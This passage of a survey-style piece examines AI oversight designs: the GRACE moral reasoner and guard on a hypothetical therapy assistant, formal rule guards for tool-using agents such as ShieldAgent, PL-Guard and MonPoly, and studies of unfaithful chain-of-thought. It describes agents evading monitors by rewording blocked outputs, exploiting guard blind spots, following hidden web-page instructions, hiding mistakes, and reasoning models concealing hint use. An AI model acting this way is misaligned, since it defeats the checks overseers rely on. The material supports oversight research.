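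All this assumes the agent causes its own exceptions. Alcaraz warns that several agents could defeat norms for one another. If one taxi blocks a road and a second then drives over the pavement, the second taxi's log correctly shows an outside cause. The overseer would have to read both logs together to notice the arrangement.

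## A therapy assistant with a separate moral reasoner

The delivery robot, Pac-Man and the taxis choose from a few moves, so a program can check every move against the rules. A language model can write any sentence, and a rule such as "protect private information" doesn't list the sentences it forbids. Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, to work with almost any kind of agent, including language models. It puts a symbolic reasoner in front of the agent and a guard behind it.

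Jahn and colleagues use the example of TherapAI, a hypothetical language-model assistant that talks with therapy patients. They state that they are not endorsing a hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.

### The objection to a single policy

Most agents choose all their actions with a single policy, π, so training an agent to be useful and training it to behave well both adjust π. Jahn and colleagues call this flattening and see four problems with it. Nobody can tell what a decision was based on. Norms that exist only implicitly in π tend to fail in unfamiliar situations. People affected by a decision have no particular rule to challenge, and testers have to check the whole policy at once.

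Two of GRACE's designers and a colleague later extended the objection in *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026). They argue that a trained policy encodes how strongly considerations count but not which of them overrides which. A norm then becomes a penalty on certain conduct. For the reward-trained agent on the bridge, for example, a large enough reward for something else would have outweighed the penalty for pushing someone.

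This seems too strong as a claim about behaviour. A network maps situations to actions, and it could act just as a robot with explicit priorities would. In the original bridge tests, the reward-trained agent pushed fewer people than the robot with a reasoner. But the network has no separate record of its priorities that a person could read and edit. An overseer has good reason to want such a record, even if an agent with one doesn't behave better.

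The norms in Neufeld's Pac-Man supervisor are readable, but Jahn and colleagues object that engineers must supply all of them beforehand. They doubt that anyone could do this for therapy, so GRACE starts with a few rules and learns more from criticism, as Dargasz's robot did.

### Actions and types of action

A concrete action, or primitive action in the paper's terms, is something the agent executes directly, such as dialling a number or generating the next few words. A longer course of action is a sequence of situations and concrete actions:

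s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …

An action type is a condition that each such sequence either meets or fails, such as "reports the risk of harm". GRACE's rules are about action types. Jahn and colleagues cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's point that one movement can have several descriptions, such as moving a finger, pulling a trigger and committing murder. The moral reasons against the movement apply because it is a murder.

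The Pac-Man supervisor connected the two levels with "counts as" rules. This is harder with language, because there are countless ways to disclose where someone is. An assistant could name the park, describe the fountain in it or mention that it is five minutes from the patient's flat. An action's type can also depend on what happens next. Dialling the emergency services counts as a report only if the assistant then says who is in danger and where.

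Jahn and colleagues write a ⊨ₛ φ to mean that action a, taken in situation s, accords with type φ. They acknowledge that whether an action accords with a type is hard to decide when outcomes are uncertain. They want to express types as formulas in a temporal logic, which can state conditions such as "eventually" or "never", but leave the details to future work.

### What passes between the modules

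GRACE divides each decision among three modules:

permitted types = moral module(observation)

proposed action = agent(permitted types, observation)

executed action = guard(proposed action, permitted types, observation)

The moral module applies a reason theory in Horty's default logic and produces a list of permitted action types. The agent, which the paper calls the decision-making module, proposes a concrete action that serves its goals and should fit one of those types. If the action fits, the guard executes it. Otherwise, the guard blocks it and may request another from the agent or suggest one itself.

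Only the moral module has to reason symbolically. It may also send the agent its reasons, so that the agent can learn why some actions are off limits. If the agent is a language model, the list and the reasons could go into the prompt. The design still needs a guard, because the model isn't guaranteed to follow them.

A moral adviser outside the three modules has the same role as the judge in Dargasz's experiments. The adviser could be a user, an expert committee, a written constitution or a combination of these.

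### The first message

TherapAI starts with two rules and one priority:

- δ₁: private(X) → protect(X)
- δ₂: wish(X) → follow(X)
- δ₁ < δ₂

X stands for whatever the rule applies to, such as an address or a request. The delivery robot's rules had no such variable. GRACE fills in X each time, so its trace can include the particular address or request. The priority lets patients waive their own privacy, for example by asking the assistant to tell a sister where they are.

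A patient with depression writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module checks whether the message meets any rule's condition. The park is the patient's location, which is private, so δ₁ applies. The patient hasn't asked for anything, so δ₂ doesn't apply. The list of permitted types has one entry, "protect the location".

The agent now can't tell the emergency services where to go. In the example, it does nothing, and the guard allows this because the agent hasn't disclosed anything.

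The trace records a private location, a privacy rule and a duty to protect the location, all of them correct. It omits self-harm because the module checks only for facts that appear in its rules. In the courier's trace, a fact that led to no conclusion could be a sign of a missing rule. TherapAI's trace has no such fact, so the overseer can notice the problem only by reading the patient's message.

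The trace also doesn't fully explain why the assistant would do nothing. The privacy rule prevents it from passing on the location, but it could still answer the patient, suggest a crisis line or ask for permission to send help. Jahn and colleagues say only that the assistant "might" do nothing. If it does, that inaction comes from the language model, and the trace explains only why the assistant didn't report the danger.

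### The adviser's correction

The adviser's objection includes the assistant's action, the type of action that was expected, and the reason it was expected. Here, the assistant did nothing, but it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable.

The moral module finds that reporting was not on its list, so it concludes that its own rules were at fault. It adds a third rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Only the privacy rule did, so the module adds:

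- δ₃: foreseeable harm(X) → report(X)
- δ₁ < δ₃

An overseer can read this change in a few seconds and see that the new rule covers any kind of harm, however slight. The trace is less clear about what "foreseeable" means. Jahn and colleagues intend the rule to apply when harm is sufficiently foreseeable, but the symbol doesn't specify the threshold.

Adding the rule also doesn't teach the module to recognise foreseeable harm. The delivery robot received its facts from the simulation, but here a component has to extract them from what patients write. A patient who says "I won't be here next week" may be going on holiday or in danger. The component that interprets such messages will probably be learned, and the paper doesn't explain how it would learn to detect a kind of fact that the adviser has just introduced.

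### The second message

The patient later sends the same message with a request not to intervene, so all three rules now apply. The assistant can't report the danger effectively and also protect the location, but δ₃ outranks δ₁, so reporting takes precedence. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, and the module has no priority between δ₂ and δ₃. The correction ranked δ₃ only above the privacy rule because the patient hadn't expressed a wish in the first message.

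The list now has two entries, "report the harm" and "respect the wish", and the agent may choose either. According to Jahn and colleagues, it can consider how great the danger is, whether an intervention is likely to succeed and how each option serves the agent's goal. In their example, the agent decides to report because reporting best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy.

The trace shows the two options and the missing priority, but not why the model chose to report. Two models might both respect the wish, one because it judges the danger to be slight and the other because its training rewarded it for keeping patients in conversation, which a report could end. Their symbolic traces would be identical. GRACE leaves the most serious decision in the example to the kind of opaque policy that its designers object to.

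Letting the model choose may still be better than picking at random, as the delivery robot did, because the model can take the danger into account. But the system could also refer such conflicts to a person, who could see in the trace which two rules clash.

If the model chooses to report and the adviser agrees, the module receives no feedback and learns no priority, so the next patient who sends such a message could get a different response.

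The list has another gap, because in Horty's logic a stronger rule defeats a weaker one even if the agent doesn't follow the stronger rule. The reporting rule therefore cancels the duty to protect the location even if the assistant respects the patient's wish and reports nothing. An assistant that didn't tell the emergency services about the park but did tell the patient's employer might then break no duty on the list.

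A similar problem arises when two duties apply without conflicting. Suppose a patient mentions their home address and asks not to talk about their family. The list then contains both "protect the address" and "avoid the family". Jahn and colleagues define the guard so that an action passes if it accords with at least one permitted type, so a message that avoided the family but disclosed the address would pass. To prevent this, the list would have to record which duties apply together, as Horty's scenarios do.

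### The guard and the telephone number

The agent proposes calling a number to report the danger. The guard checks whether the call fits that purpose, and may reject it if, for instance, the number doesn't belong to an emergency service. The trace can show the proposed number and the result of the check, and an overseer can easily verify both.

However, the agent sends the guard only the proposed action, not the type of action it is meant to be. Calling a wrong number doesn't interfere with the patient's plan, so it arguably counts as the other permitted type, respecting the wish. The guard would catch the error only if the agent also stated that it was trying to report. That statement would also be useful in the trace, because it would show which option the model had chosen, though still not why.

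The number is also the easiest part of the call to check. Once someone answers, the assistant has to name the right park and describe the danger clearly, and the guard has to judge those words as the assistant produces them. A guard that can do this will probably need a learned component.

In *Norms at a Price*, Baum and colleagues warn against making the whole guard a learned model, because a capable agent could learn to predict what the guard will miss. They want a symbolic core that engineers can verify, with learned components used only to read the facts and to check whether concrete actions fit permitted types. They expect these components to make mistakes that favour no particular outcome, since the components have no task of their own, but acknowledge that the agent could still look for the components' blind spots.

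This is a reasonable division of labour, but in therapy most of the difficulty is in the learned parts. The logic needs only three rules to handle both messages, while recognising a veiled threat of self-harm or an indirect disclosure is much harder. Even random mistakes by the guard can favour the agent's goals if the agent may try again after each rejection, because an agent that keeps rewording a forbidden message will eventually find a version that the guard fails to recognise.

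### Finding the module at fault

When the adviser objects to an action, the moral module can check whether the list it sent to the agent included the expected type, and whether the action matched anything on that list. In each of the following cases, the adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger.

| What the assistant did | Reporting on the list? | Action fitted the list? | Where the fault lies |
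|---|---|---|---|
| did nothing after the first message | no | yes | moral module: missing rule |
| told the patient's employer about the park after the first message | no | no | moral module, and also agent and guard |
| dialled a wrong number when reporting was the only permitted type | yes | no | agent and guard |
| respected the wish after the second message | yes | yes | moral module: missing priority |

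Jahn and colleagues' general description of the diagnosis allows for both comparisons. In their worked example, though, the module places the fault with itself because reporting was missing from the list. This test works for the first message. After the second message, reporting is on the list, so the same test would place the fault with the agent and the guard, although both did what the list allowed. The module would then not add the missing priority. It needs both comparisons to get all four cases right.

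The second comparison also depends on judging correctly whether the action fitted the list. Suppose the guard's directory of emergency numbers is out of date and the assistant calls a disconnected line. If the moral module investigates using the same directory, it will classify the call as a proper report and attribute the failure to its own rules. The investigation would need a separate source for the number.

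New rules may not help even when the moral module is at fault. If the module already has the reporting rule but interprets "I won't be here next week" as a reference to a holiday, the adviser's feedback contains a rule it already has. Following the procedure in the example, the module would give that rule priority over any others that applied, but would still misinterpret the next such message. To find this fault, the overseer has to compare the recorded facts with what the patient wrote.

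The diagnosis also assumes that the adviser is right. Jahn and colleagues note that the adviser usually doesn't see the full situation and may have different information from the agent. An adviser who sees only the latest message might not know that the patient was quoting a song they had discussed earlier. The module would accept the objection anyway, because the adviser has the final say.

Knowing which module failed also helps show who is responsible. In their paper on anticipatory oversight, Baum and colleagues distinguish a specification failure, in which the person in charge gave the agent incomplete or unsuitable rules, from a compliance failure, in which the system doesn't follow the rules it has. A wrong number that gets past the guard would be a compliance failure, for which they hold the provider responsible. The missing reporting rule looks more like a specification failure, but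 GRACE's rules are expected to be incomplete at first. An operator could therefore claim that the system was still learning, though that would be a poor excuse in a service for people at risk of harming themselves.

### Software and missing tests

Jahn and colleagues present TherapAI only as a worked example and report no experiments with it. They say two proof-of-concept implementations show the approach is feasible. Their references list both as software that Dargasz released in January 2026. One, rbama, applies the approach to reinforcement learning. Dargasz abbreviates "reason-based artificial moral agent" to RBAMA in her thesis, so this is presumably the delivery robot's software or a successor to it. The other, guardiance, applies the approach to language models.

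The GRACE paper gives no measurements from either program, and no test results for guardiance appear to have been published elsewhere. The delivery robot's tests are the closest evidence, but they are weak evidence about therapy because the robot didn't have to interpret language and had only a few possible actions. Other projects have measured how well formal guards work on language-model agents, though with different designs.

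Jahn and colleagues are developing a full open-source version. They plan to measure how much the moral module and guard slow the agent down or make it worse at its task, and how reliably it follows its norms, including in new situations. They also plan studies with human overseers to test how well the system incorporates their advice and how good its justifications are. In September 2026, Baum and colleagues still described it as an open question whether current designs, including GRACE, meet their requirements for oversight.

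The most basic parts of the design are untested for a therapy assistant. No one has published results on whether the moral module can recognise danger in a patient's own words, whether the guard can catch an indirect disclosure, or whether clinicians can put their objections into the form the module needs.

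## Language-model agents checked against formal rules

Other researchers have tested guards like GRACE's on language models, in settings that are easier to specify than therapy. In most of these tests, the model is an agent that calls tools, which are functions for tasks such as deleting a file or transferring money. A tool call has a name and arguments, so a program can check it against a rule more easily than it can check a sentence. Before the call runs, the guard works out which facts hold, applies the rules and gives a verdict that a person can inspect.

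### From a company handbook to a blocked deletion

Suppose a web agent is managing a project on GitLab, a platform for software developers, and is about to delete a dataset. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, describe a guard that takes its rules from documents such as GitLab's company handbook. It would handle the deletion as follows:

1. Before deployment, the language model GPT-4o splits the handbook into separate policies. It records each one's definitions, scope and source. One policy forbids users to access, modify, delete or pass on confidential information without authorisation.
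2. GPT-4o turns the policy into a rule about predicates, which are statements that can be true or false: (data is confidential AND NOT user authorised) → NOT delete data.
3. GPT-4o revises the rules. It splits compound rules, replaces vague predicates with observable ones and merges duplicates. Human experts may then correct the result.
4. When the agent proposes the deletion, the guard retrieves the rules about deleting data.
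5. The guard plans how to find out whether the data is confidential and whether the user is authorised. It can search the agent's earlier steps, put a yes-or-no question to a small model or call a content-moderation service.
6. It writes and runs code that tests each rule against the answers. If the data is confidential and the user has no authorisation, the deletion breaks the rule.
7. It combines the results into a verdict of safe or unsafe, and gives an explanation and a list of the violated rules.

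An overseer can trace the verdict back to a paragraph in the handbook, which makes translation errors easier to find. The published version of this rule may contain one. It defines the authorisation predicate as "The user has authorized to perform actions on the data", which could mean that the user is entitled to delete the data or has told the agent to delete it. On the second reading, an employee with no right to the data could authorise the deletion by asking for it. The trace would record "authorised" in both cases, so the overseer would have to compare the definition with the handbook.

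### Weights on the rules

Rules can conflict, and GPT-4o may have extracted some of them badly. Chen and colleagues therefore give each rule a weight and combine the rules for each action in what they call a probabilistic rule circuit. The circuit compares two outcomes, one in which the agent acts and one in which it doesn't:

score of an outcome = e^(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

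Suppose the rule against unauthorised deletion has a weight of 2 and no other rule applies. Deleting the data breaks the rule, so it scores e⁰ = 1. Leaving the data alone satisfies the rule and scores e² ≈ 7.39. Dividing each score by their sum gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The guard subtracts the second from the first and gets −0.76. If the operator has set the threshold at 0, the guard blocks the deletion. If the user had been authorised, both outcomes would have satisfied the rule, the difference would have been 0, and the deletion would have gone ahead.

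If another rule, with a weight of 3, requires the agent to delete customer data on request, deleting scores e³ ≈ 20.1 and not deleting still scores 7.39, a normalized difference of about 0.46. The guard therefore allows the deletion even though it breaks the confidentiality rule. A higher-priority rule would also override the weaker one in Horty's logic, where no number of lower-priority defaults can defeat a higher one. The guard adds weights, however, so two rules with a weight of 2 would together outweigh the deletion rule. The overseer needs the weights as well as the list of violated rules to understand such a verdict.

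Chen and colleagues learn each rule's weight from runs labelled safe or unsafe. This reduces false alarms from inaccurate rules, but makes the weights harder to interpret. A low weight may mean the rule is unimportant, GPT-4o extracted it badly, or the guard often misjudges its predicates.

### Probabilities on the facts

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, leave the rules unweighted and express uncertainty about the facts. Their guard checks a chatbot's replies, not tool calls. The simplest version of their policy tells the model to refuse harmful requests, but not to refuse harmless ones just because they mention a dangerous topic. The researchers wrote the rules with help from a language model and checked them by hand:

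- unsafe compliance: the request is harmful AND the reply gives harmful instructions
- over-refusal: the request is harmless in context AND the reply refuses

Suppose a user asks how to blow up a balloon, and the chatbot refuses. For each predicate, the guard asks a language model whether it is true. It then compares how likely the model is to answer "True" or "False":

probability of the predicate = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

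For example, if the model gives "True" a probability of 0.52 and "False" 0.08, the predicate gets 0.52 / 0.60 ≈ 0.867. This is the value that Chatterji and colleagues report for "the reply refuses". The value for "harmless in context" was 0.621. ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain facts, then multiplies them:

probability of over-refusal = 0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54

The result was above the 0.5 threshold, so the guard recommended answering helpfully. The probability of unsafe compliance was 0.25. If that had been above 0.5, it would have taken precedence, and the guard would have recommended a refusal or a rewrite. The chatbot writes a new reply with the recommendation in its prompt, and in this case it answered the question. The guard doesn't check the second reply, so the chatbot could have ignored the recommendation.

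Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the predicates are independent. Their independence is doubtful because one model estimates both from the same text, so a single misreading could distort both values. Multiplying also makes the threshold stricter than it looks. If each predicate has a probability of 0.7, the rule gets only 0.49 and the guard doesn't act on it.

Large policies have the opposite problem. If eight independent rules each had a 10 percent chance of being broken, the chance that at least one was broken would be 57 percent, even though no single violation was likely. PL-Guard avoids this by comparing only the probability of the most likely violation with the threshold.

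### Approval before deletion

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a run. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked recorded runs against such rules using temporal logic, which can express "always", "earlier" and "within 24 hours". One of their rules covers destructive actions such as deleting or cancelling something:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

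The box □ means "always", ∀a means "for every action a", and ⧫ means "at some point up to now". The rule therefore means that whenever the agent performs a destructive action, that action must already have been approved. The rule doesn't require the agent to carry out every approved action. It also doesn't specify who must approve or how recent the approval must be, although the logic can include a time limit. The other four rules have the same form and cover disabling protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings or devices.

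In one recorded run, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. A program sorts these four tool calls by the words in their names. It discards the search and the read, labels the third call an approval and the fourth a destructive action, and passes these two events to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program. Because the approval came before the deletion, MonPoly raises no alarm. In another run, the agent exports data without approval, and MonPoly reports a violation.

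MonPoly's version of the rule is weaker than the formula because it accepts any earlier approval in the same run, even one for a different action. The label "approval" also means only that the agent called a tool with "confirm" in its name, not that a person agreed. The run with the deletion comes from a collection that contains only attacks, so MonPoly missed an attack even though it applied its rule correctly.

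### Accuracy, false alarms and delay

The three systems were tested on different material, so their results don't form a ranking.

| System | Test material | Harm detected or prevented | False alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 3,110 web-agent runs, half of them unsafe | about 91% of verdicts correct | 4.8% of safe runs | 31–34 seconds per run |
| PL-Guard | 450 chat prompts, 200 of them unsafe | unsafe replies cut from 22% to 0.5% | 14.4% of safe prompts | 30 seconds per prompt, including the replies |
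| MonPoly, on AgentDojo | 6,680 attacked runs and 123 ordinary ones | 70.1% of successful attacks | 29.3% of ordinary runs | at least 52,000 events per second on its test logs |
| MonPoly, on STAC | 483 attacks | 71.8% of attacks | no ordinary runs to test | as above |

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from 960 instructions in six web environments, including a shop, a forum and GitLab. They produced the unsafe runs by attacking a web agent until it broke at least one policy. Human annotators then checked each verdict and the list of violated rules.

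ShieldAgent identified 90.1 percent of the violated rules. GPT-4o, when given the whole policy and asked for a verdict, was right about 75 percent of the time but identified only 31.5 percent of the violated rules, so an overseer may get an accurate verdict without learning what went wrong. ShieldAgent's explanations require about ten calls to GPT-4o per run, compared with one for the simple prompt. Checking every rule in turn took about 29 calls and more than 75 seconds.

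ShieldAgent's false-alarm rate would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are much rarer than in the benchmark. The published figures imply that ShieldAgent catches about 87 percent of unsafe runs. If 100 runs in 10,000 were unsafe, it would catch about 87 and wrongly flag about 475 safe ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

In another test, ShieldAgent gave a web agent feedback at each step. The share of completed GitLab tasks in which the agent followed the policy rose from 22.8 to 50.7 percent, but it still broke a policy in about half of them.

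PL-Guard's percentages come from small counts. Its chatbot gave one unsafe reply to the 200 unsafe prompts and wrongly refused or limited 36 of the 250 safe ones. When a language model judged the replies without formal rules, there were 12 unsafe replies and 13 wrong refusals or limits. PL-Guard therefore made more mistakes overall, but fewer of the more dangerous kind. Putting the policy in the chatbot's prompt prevented every unsafe reply but led to 83 unnecessary refusals. All these counts rely on another language model's assessment of the replies.

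MonPoly adds almost no delay because it checks the rules without a language model. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, it raised an alarm before the final harmful call, so a live guard might have prevented the harm. But Kekatos and colleagues only replayed recordings, so their results don't show how an agent would respond to being blocked. They consider the five general rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

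### Errors in the rules and errors in grounding

ShieldAgent's published results don't separate errors in the rules from errors in grounding. When ShieldAgent misses a violation, GPT-4o may have extracted the rule badly, or the guard may have misclassified confidential data as public.

Individual cases can be diagnosed from PL-Guard's traces, although its overall error rates also combine the two causes. In one test, a user asked about obtaining another person's official record. The guard gave "harmful request" a probability of 0.060 and "harmful instructions" 0.107, which put the probability of unsafe compliance at 0.006. The guard allowed the chatbot's reply, which directed the user to the appropriate government office, but the evaluator counted the reply as unsafe.

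Chatterji and colleagues attribute the error to grounding, because ProbLog calculated correctly from the values it received. But they also propose new predicates for other people's records and for whether the user is authorised, which suggests the policy was missing a distinction. They add that the benchmark's label is debatable, because sending someone to the proper office is arguably safe. The trace lets readers debate these explanations, but it isn't enough to decide between them.

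Kekatos and colleagues measured grounding separately. They labelled 54 tools by hand, without looking at how the labels would affect detection, and compared their labels with the program's. The program gave 47 tools, or 87 percent, exactly the right label.

They also found a grounding error. The program treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, because "ack" is short for "acknowledge". The name of the messaging service Slack contains the same letters, so inviting someone to Slack counted as approving everything that followed. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

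When the researchers replaced the program's labels for the 54 tools with their own, detection on AgentDojo rose further, to 79.9 percent, but false alarms also rose, from 29.3 to 43.9 percent. Most of the false alarms therefore don't come from bad grounding. With better labels, the monitor detects more risky actions, and ordinary tasks contain many of them.

The main difficulty is that AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and can't approve anything later, so the rule "no transfer without approval" forbids every transfer. In τ-bench, another collection of recorded runs, the agent has to ask before changing anything, and 52.5 percent of the runs contain a user's permission before such a change. The approval rules might cause far fewer false alarms there. Kekatos and colleagues couldn't test how well the rules detect attacks in τ-bench, because it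 has no attack labels.

A more specific rule also helped reduce false alarms in the banking tasks. The researchers replaced the rule on moving money with one that flags only transfers to recipients who don't appear in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 ordinary runs to 6, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

MonPoly probably calculated correctly, since three other checks, including one by a program whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347 attacks in STAC. With better labels, it would have caught only about six more, so catching most of the missed attacks would require new rules. Many of them ended in actions that none of the five rules covers, such as a calendar change.

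*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) experimentally separates grounding from reasoning. In their system, TRAC, a language model labels what happened at each step, and temporal logic determines whether the sequence breaks a rule. The researchers ran TRAC once with a language model's labels and once with perfect labels taken from the simulation, so any difference between the verdicts had to come from errors in the model's labels.

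They also gave perfect labels to language models and asked them to judge whole runs without the logic. This didn't reliably improve the models' verdicts. Much of their difficulty therefore lay in reasoning about the sequence of events. Small models that only labelled events for TRAC did better than the largest models judging alone. In a separate test with artificial event logs, smaller models became less accurate when about ten steps separated two related events. The most capable models handled simple rules well but failed on complex ones. A logic program doesn't lose accuracy as the log grows, though newer models may do better than those tested.

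Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labels are perfect. Neither the proof nor the experiments can reveal a badly written rule, because the perfect-label version uses the same formula. For example, they discuss a rule that any valid invoice must eventually be paid. No log can show a violation of this rule, since it sets no deadline and the payment could still arrive later. If a company meant "within 30 days", TRAC's verdicts would be correct for the rule as written, but it would not flag late payments.

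### Rules that change during deployment

People often notice missing rules only when an agent is in use. *VEPA* by Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) describes a guard that revises its formal rules from feedback. A language model converts each proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and the purpose. Rules then allow or block the action. For example, a rule might block sending confidential data outside the company.

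Suppose feedback shows that the guard should have let the agent send confidential accounts to an outside auditor. A language model proposes a change, such as a rule that allows sending data for an audit. An ordinary program then checks two things:

- Every rule must use fields and values that the system recognises.
- No action may fall under both a rule that allows it and a rule that refuses it.

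The proposal fails the second check because sending confidential data to an outside auditor falls under both rules. The program returns this example to the language model, which can narrow the first rule to purposes other than audits. The delivery robot and TherapAI kept both rules and ranked them. VEPA has no ranking, so it must write each exception into the rule. A single verdict is therefore easy to read, but rules with many exceptions could become long.

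The program also scores each candidate on how many past mistakes it corrects and how many correct decisions it reverses. A reversal lowers the score but doesn't disqualify the candidate, so an update can still introduce errors.

Even an accepted rule has no effect until enough labelled cases support it. VEPA starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n supporting cases and no contrary ones, its median estimate of the rule's error rate is:

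1 − 0.5^(1/(n + 1))

The rule takes effect when this figure is at most 5 percent. Twelve cases give 5.2 percent and thirteen give 4.8, so a rule needs at least thirteen. One contrary case raises the requirement to about 32. This requirement keeps the guard from adopting rules too hastily, but it also delays rules about rare dangers. An operator might not want to wait for thirteen examples of a catastrophic action. Until a rule takes effect, a language model can make the decision, but without the formal guarantees.

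Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three collections of recorded runs. By the end, its active rules covered between 80 and 89 percent of new actions. In a test that mixed the three collections, removing the program's checks lowered the F1 score by 0.13, where a score of 1 means no missed dangers and no false alarms. The guarantees don't cover grounding, the step in which the language model fills in the fields.

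### Whose reasons the record contains

The traces of all these guards show why the guard allowed or blocked an action, but not why the agent proposed it. When ShieldAgent blocks the deletion on GitLab, its record shows that the data was confidential and that the user had no authorisation. That record would be the same whether the agent had confused two datasets, followed an instruction hidden on a web page or tried to remove evidence of an earlier mistake. By contrast, the reasons shown for the delivery robot were the ones that determined its duties.

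There is a good case that the guard's reasons are enough for oversight, because an agent that acts only through tools can do harm only through the calls the guard allows. The guard also doesn't need an honest account from the agent, just as a bank that requires two signatures for a large payment doesn't need to know the clerk's motives.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about military staff work. Armed forces buy their language models from vendors, who update them on their own schedule, so the forces can't rely on retraining to control a model, but they can control its connection to the systems it acts on. The officer who accepts a model's recommendation becomes responsible for it and needs to know which obligation the guard checked and on what evidence. The paper's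 guard can also return an uncertain verdict, which prevents a definite refusal when a component's result is only a guess.

This argument is strongest when a rule concerns a specific, observable action. For example, an agent's motives don't affect whether it deleted a file without approval. A complete log of approvals and deletions is enough to determine that, provided that the rule's terms are correctly matched to the logged events.

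The argument is weaker for actions that no rule covers. An allowed action shows only that the guard found no sufficient objection. In their offline study, Kekatos and colleagues estimate that about 29 percent of the STAC attacks involve content problems, such as harmful text, that their monitor can't judge. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring behaviour from outside can't detect every kind of failure. The taxi that waited until evening so that it could speed would also have passed a guard that checked each step against its rules.

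The overseer also needs to know the agent's reasons in order to choose a remedy. If the agent confused two datasets, clearer names might solve the problem. If it was trying to hide a mistake, the overseer should probably take away its access to other tools too, including those it has used correctly. Blocked proposals provide some evidence, since an agent that keeps trying to delete audit logs deserves suspicion whatever its reasons. But an agent that has never proposed anything forbidden may not have had an occasion to.

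For this reason, a clean record under the guard is a weak reason to give an agent more freedom. The guard makes the combined system follow the rules, but doesn't show that the agent would respect them on its own. As with the shielded courier, the overseer would have to find out what the agent would do without the guard, or examine other evidence of its reasons, such as the reasoning it writes out before acting.

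## Language models that write out their own reasons

Before proposing to delete the GitLab dataset, an agent might write that the dataset is an old copy, that the handbook lets project owners delete copies, and that the agent will therefore delete this one. Like the delivery robot's reasoning, this has a fact, a rule and a conclusion, but the same neural network wrote the reasons and proposed the deletion, without a separate reasoner to derive the conclusion.

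A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. The model generates text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on all the text so far. The steps it has written therefore become part of the input for its answer, which often helps with hard problems. Companies now train "reasoning models", such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought.

However, the model doesn't have to use the reasoning it wrote. The original question is still part of the input, so the network can work out an answer from the question alone and write steps that fit it. The GitLab agent might propose the deletion because of an instruction hidden on a web page, and mention the handbook because explanations in its training data often cited a policy. An overseer can check whether the handbook contains the rule and whether the rule permits the deletion, but even if both are true,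 the overseer still won't know whether the rule influenced the agent's choice.

### Consistency and intervention

Researchers test written reasoning in two main ways. A consistency test asks whether the steps support the answer. An intervention test changes a step and checks whether the answer changes with it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define both for small sums such as this one:

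2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The model receives the sum on the left, writes the middle expression as its reasoning and gives the last number as its answer. The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The chain passes the consistency test because 2 × 9 is 18 and 18 − 19 gives 96.

Now suppose an experimenter replaces the 18 with 30 and lets the model continue.

| How the model gets its answer | Chain it writes by itself | Its answer after "30 − 19" |
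|---|---|---|
| from the written step | 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 | 11 |
| from the original sum | 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96 | 96 |

Both models pass the consistency test with the same chain, but only the model that answers 11 passes the intervention test. The other model would have given the same answer whatever the middle step was.

Wang and colleagues trained small networks on two million such chains, some of which contained random errors. When few of the middle steps were wrong, the networks learned to use them. Ignoring the steps would have worked just as well on error-free data, but calculating 18 − 19 takes one operation and the original sum takes two. Wang and colleagues think training favours the simpler rule. Once the share of wrong steps passed a threshold, the networks learned to work from the original sum instead. Language models learn from human explanations, many of them incomplete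 or mistaken, and might also learn to ignore written steps, though these networks were tiny and their reasoning had only one step.

An intervention test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not what led the model to write the text. The GitLab agent might write a paragraph about the handbook to justify following the web page's instruction, and then rely on that paragraph. Changing the paragraph would change the action, but the web page would not appear in the trace. To find hidden causes like this, researchers change something in the input and check whether it appears in the model's stated reasons.

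### Twelve models and a misleading hint

Turpin and colleagues found in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that models followed biases in their prompts without mentioning them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

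Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint.

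One hint only moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the runs that used them.

| Source of the suggested answer, according to the hint | Runs influenced | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by key phrases and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
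| a Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| an answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automated grading system | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
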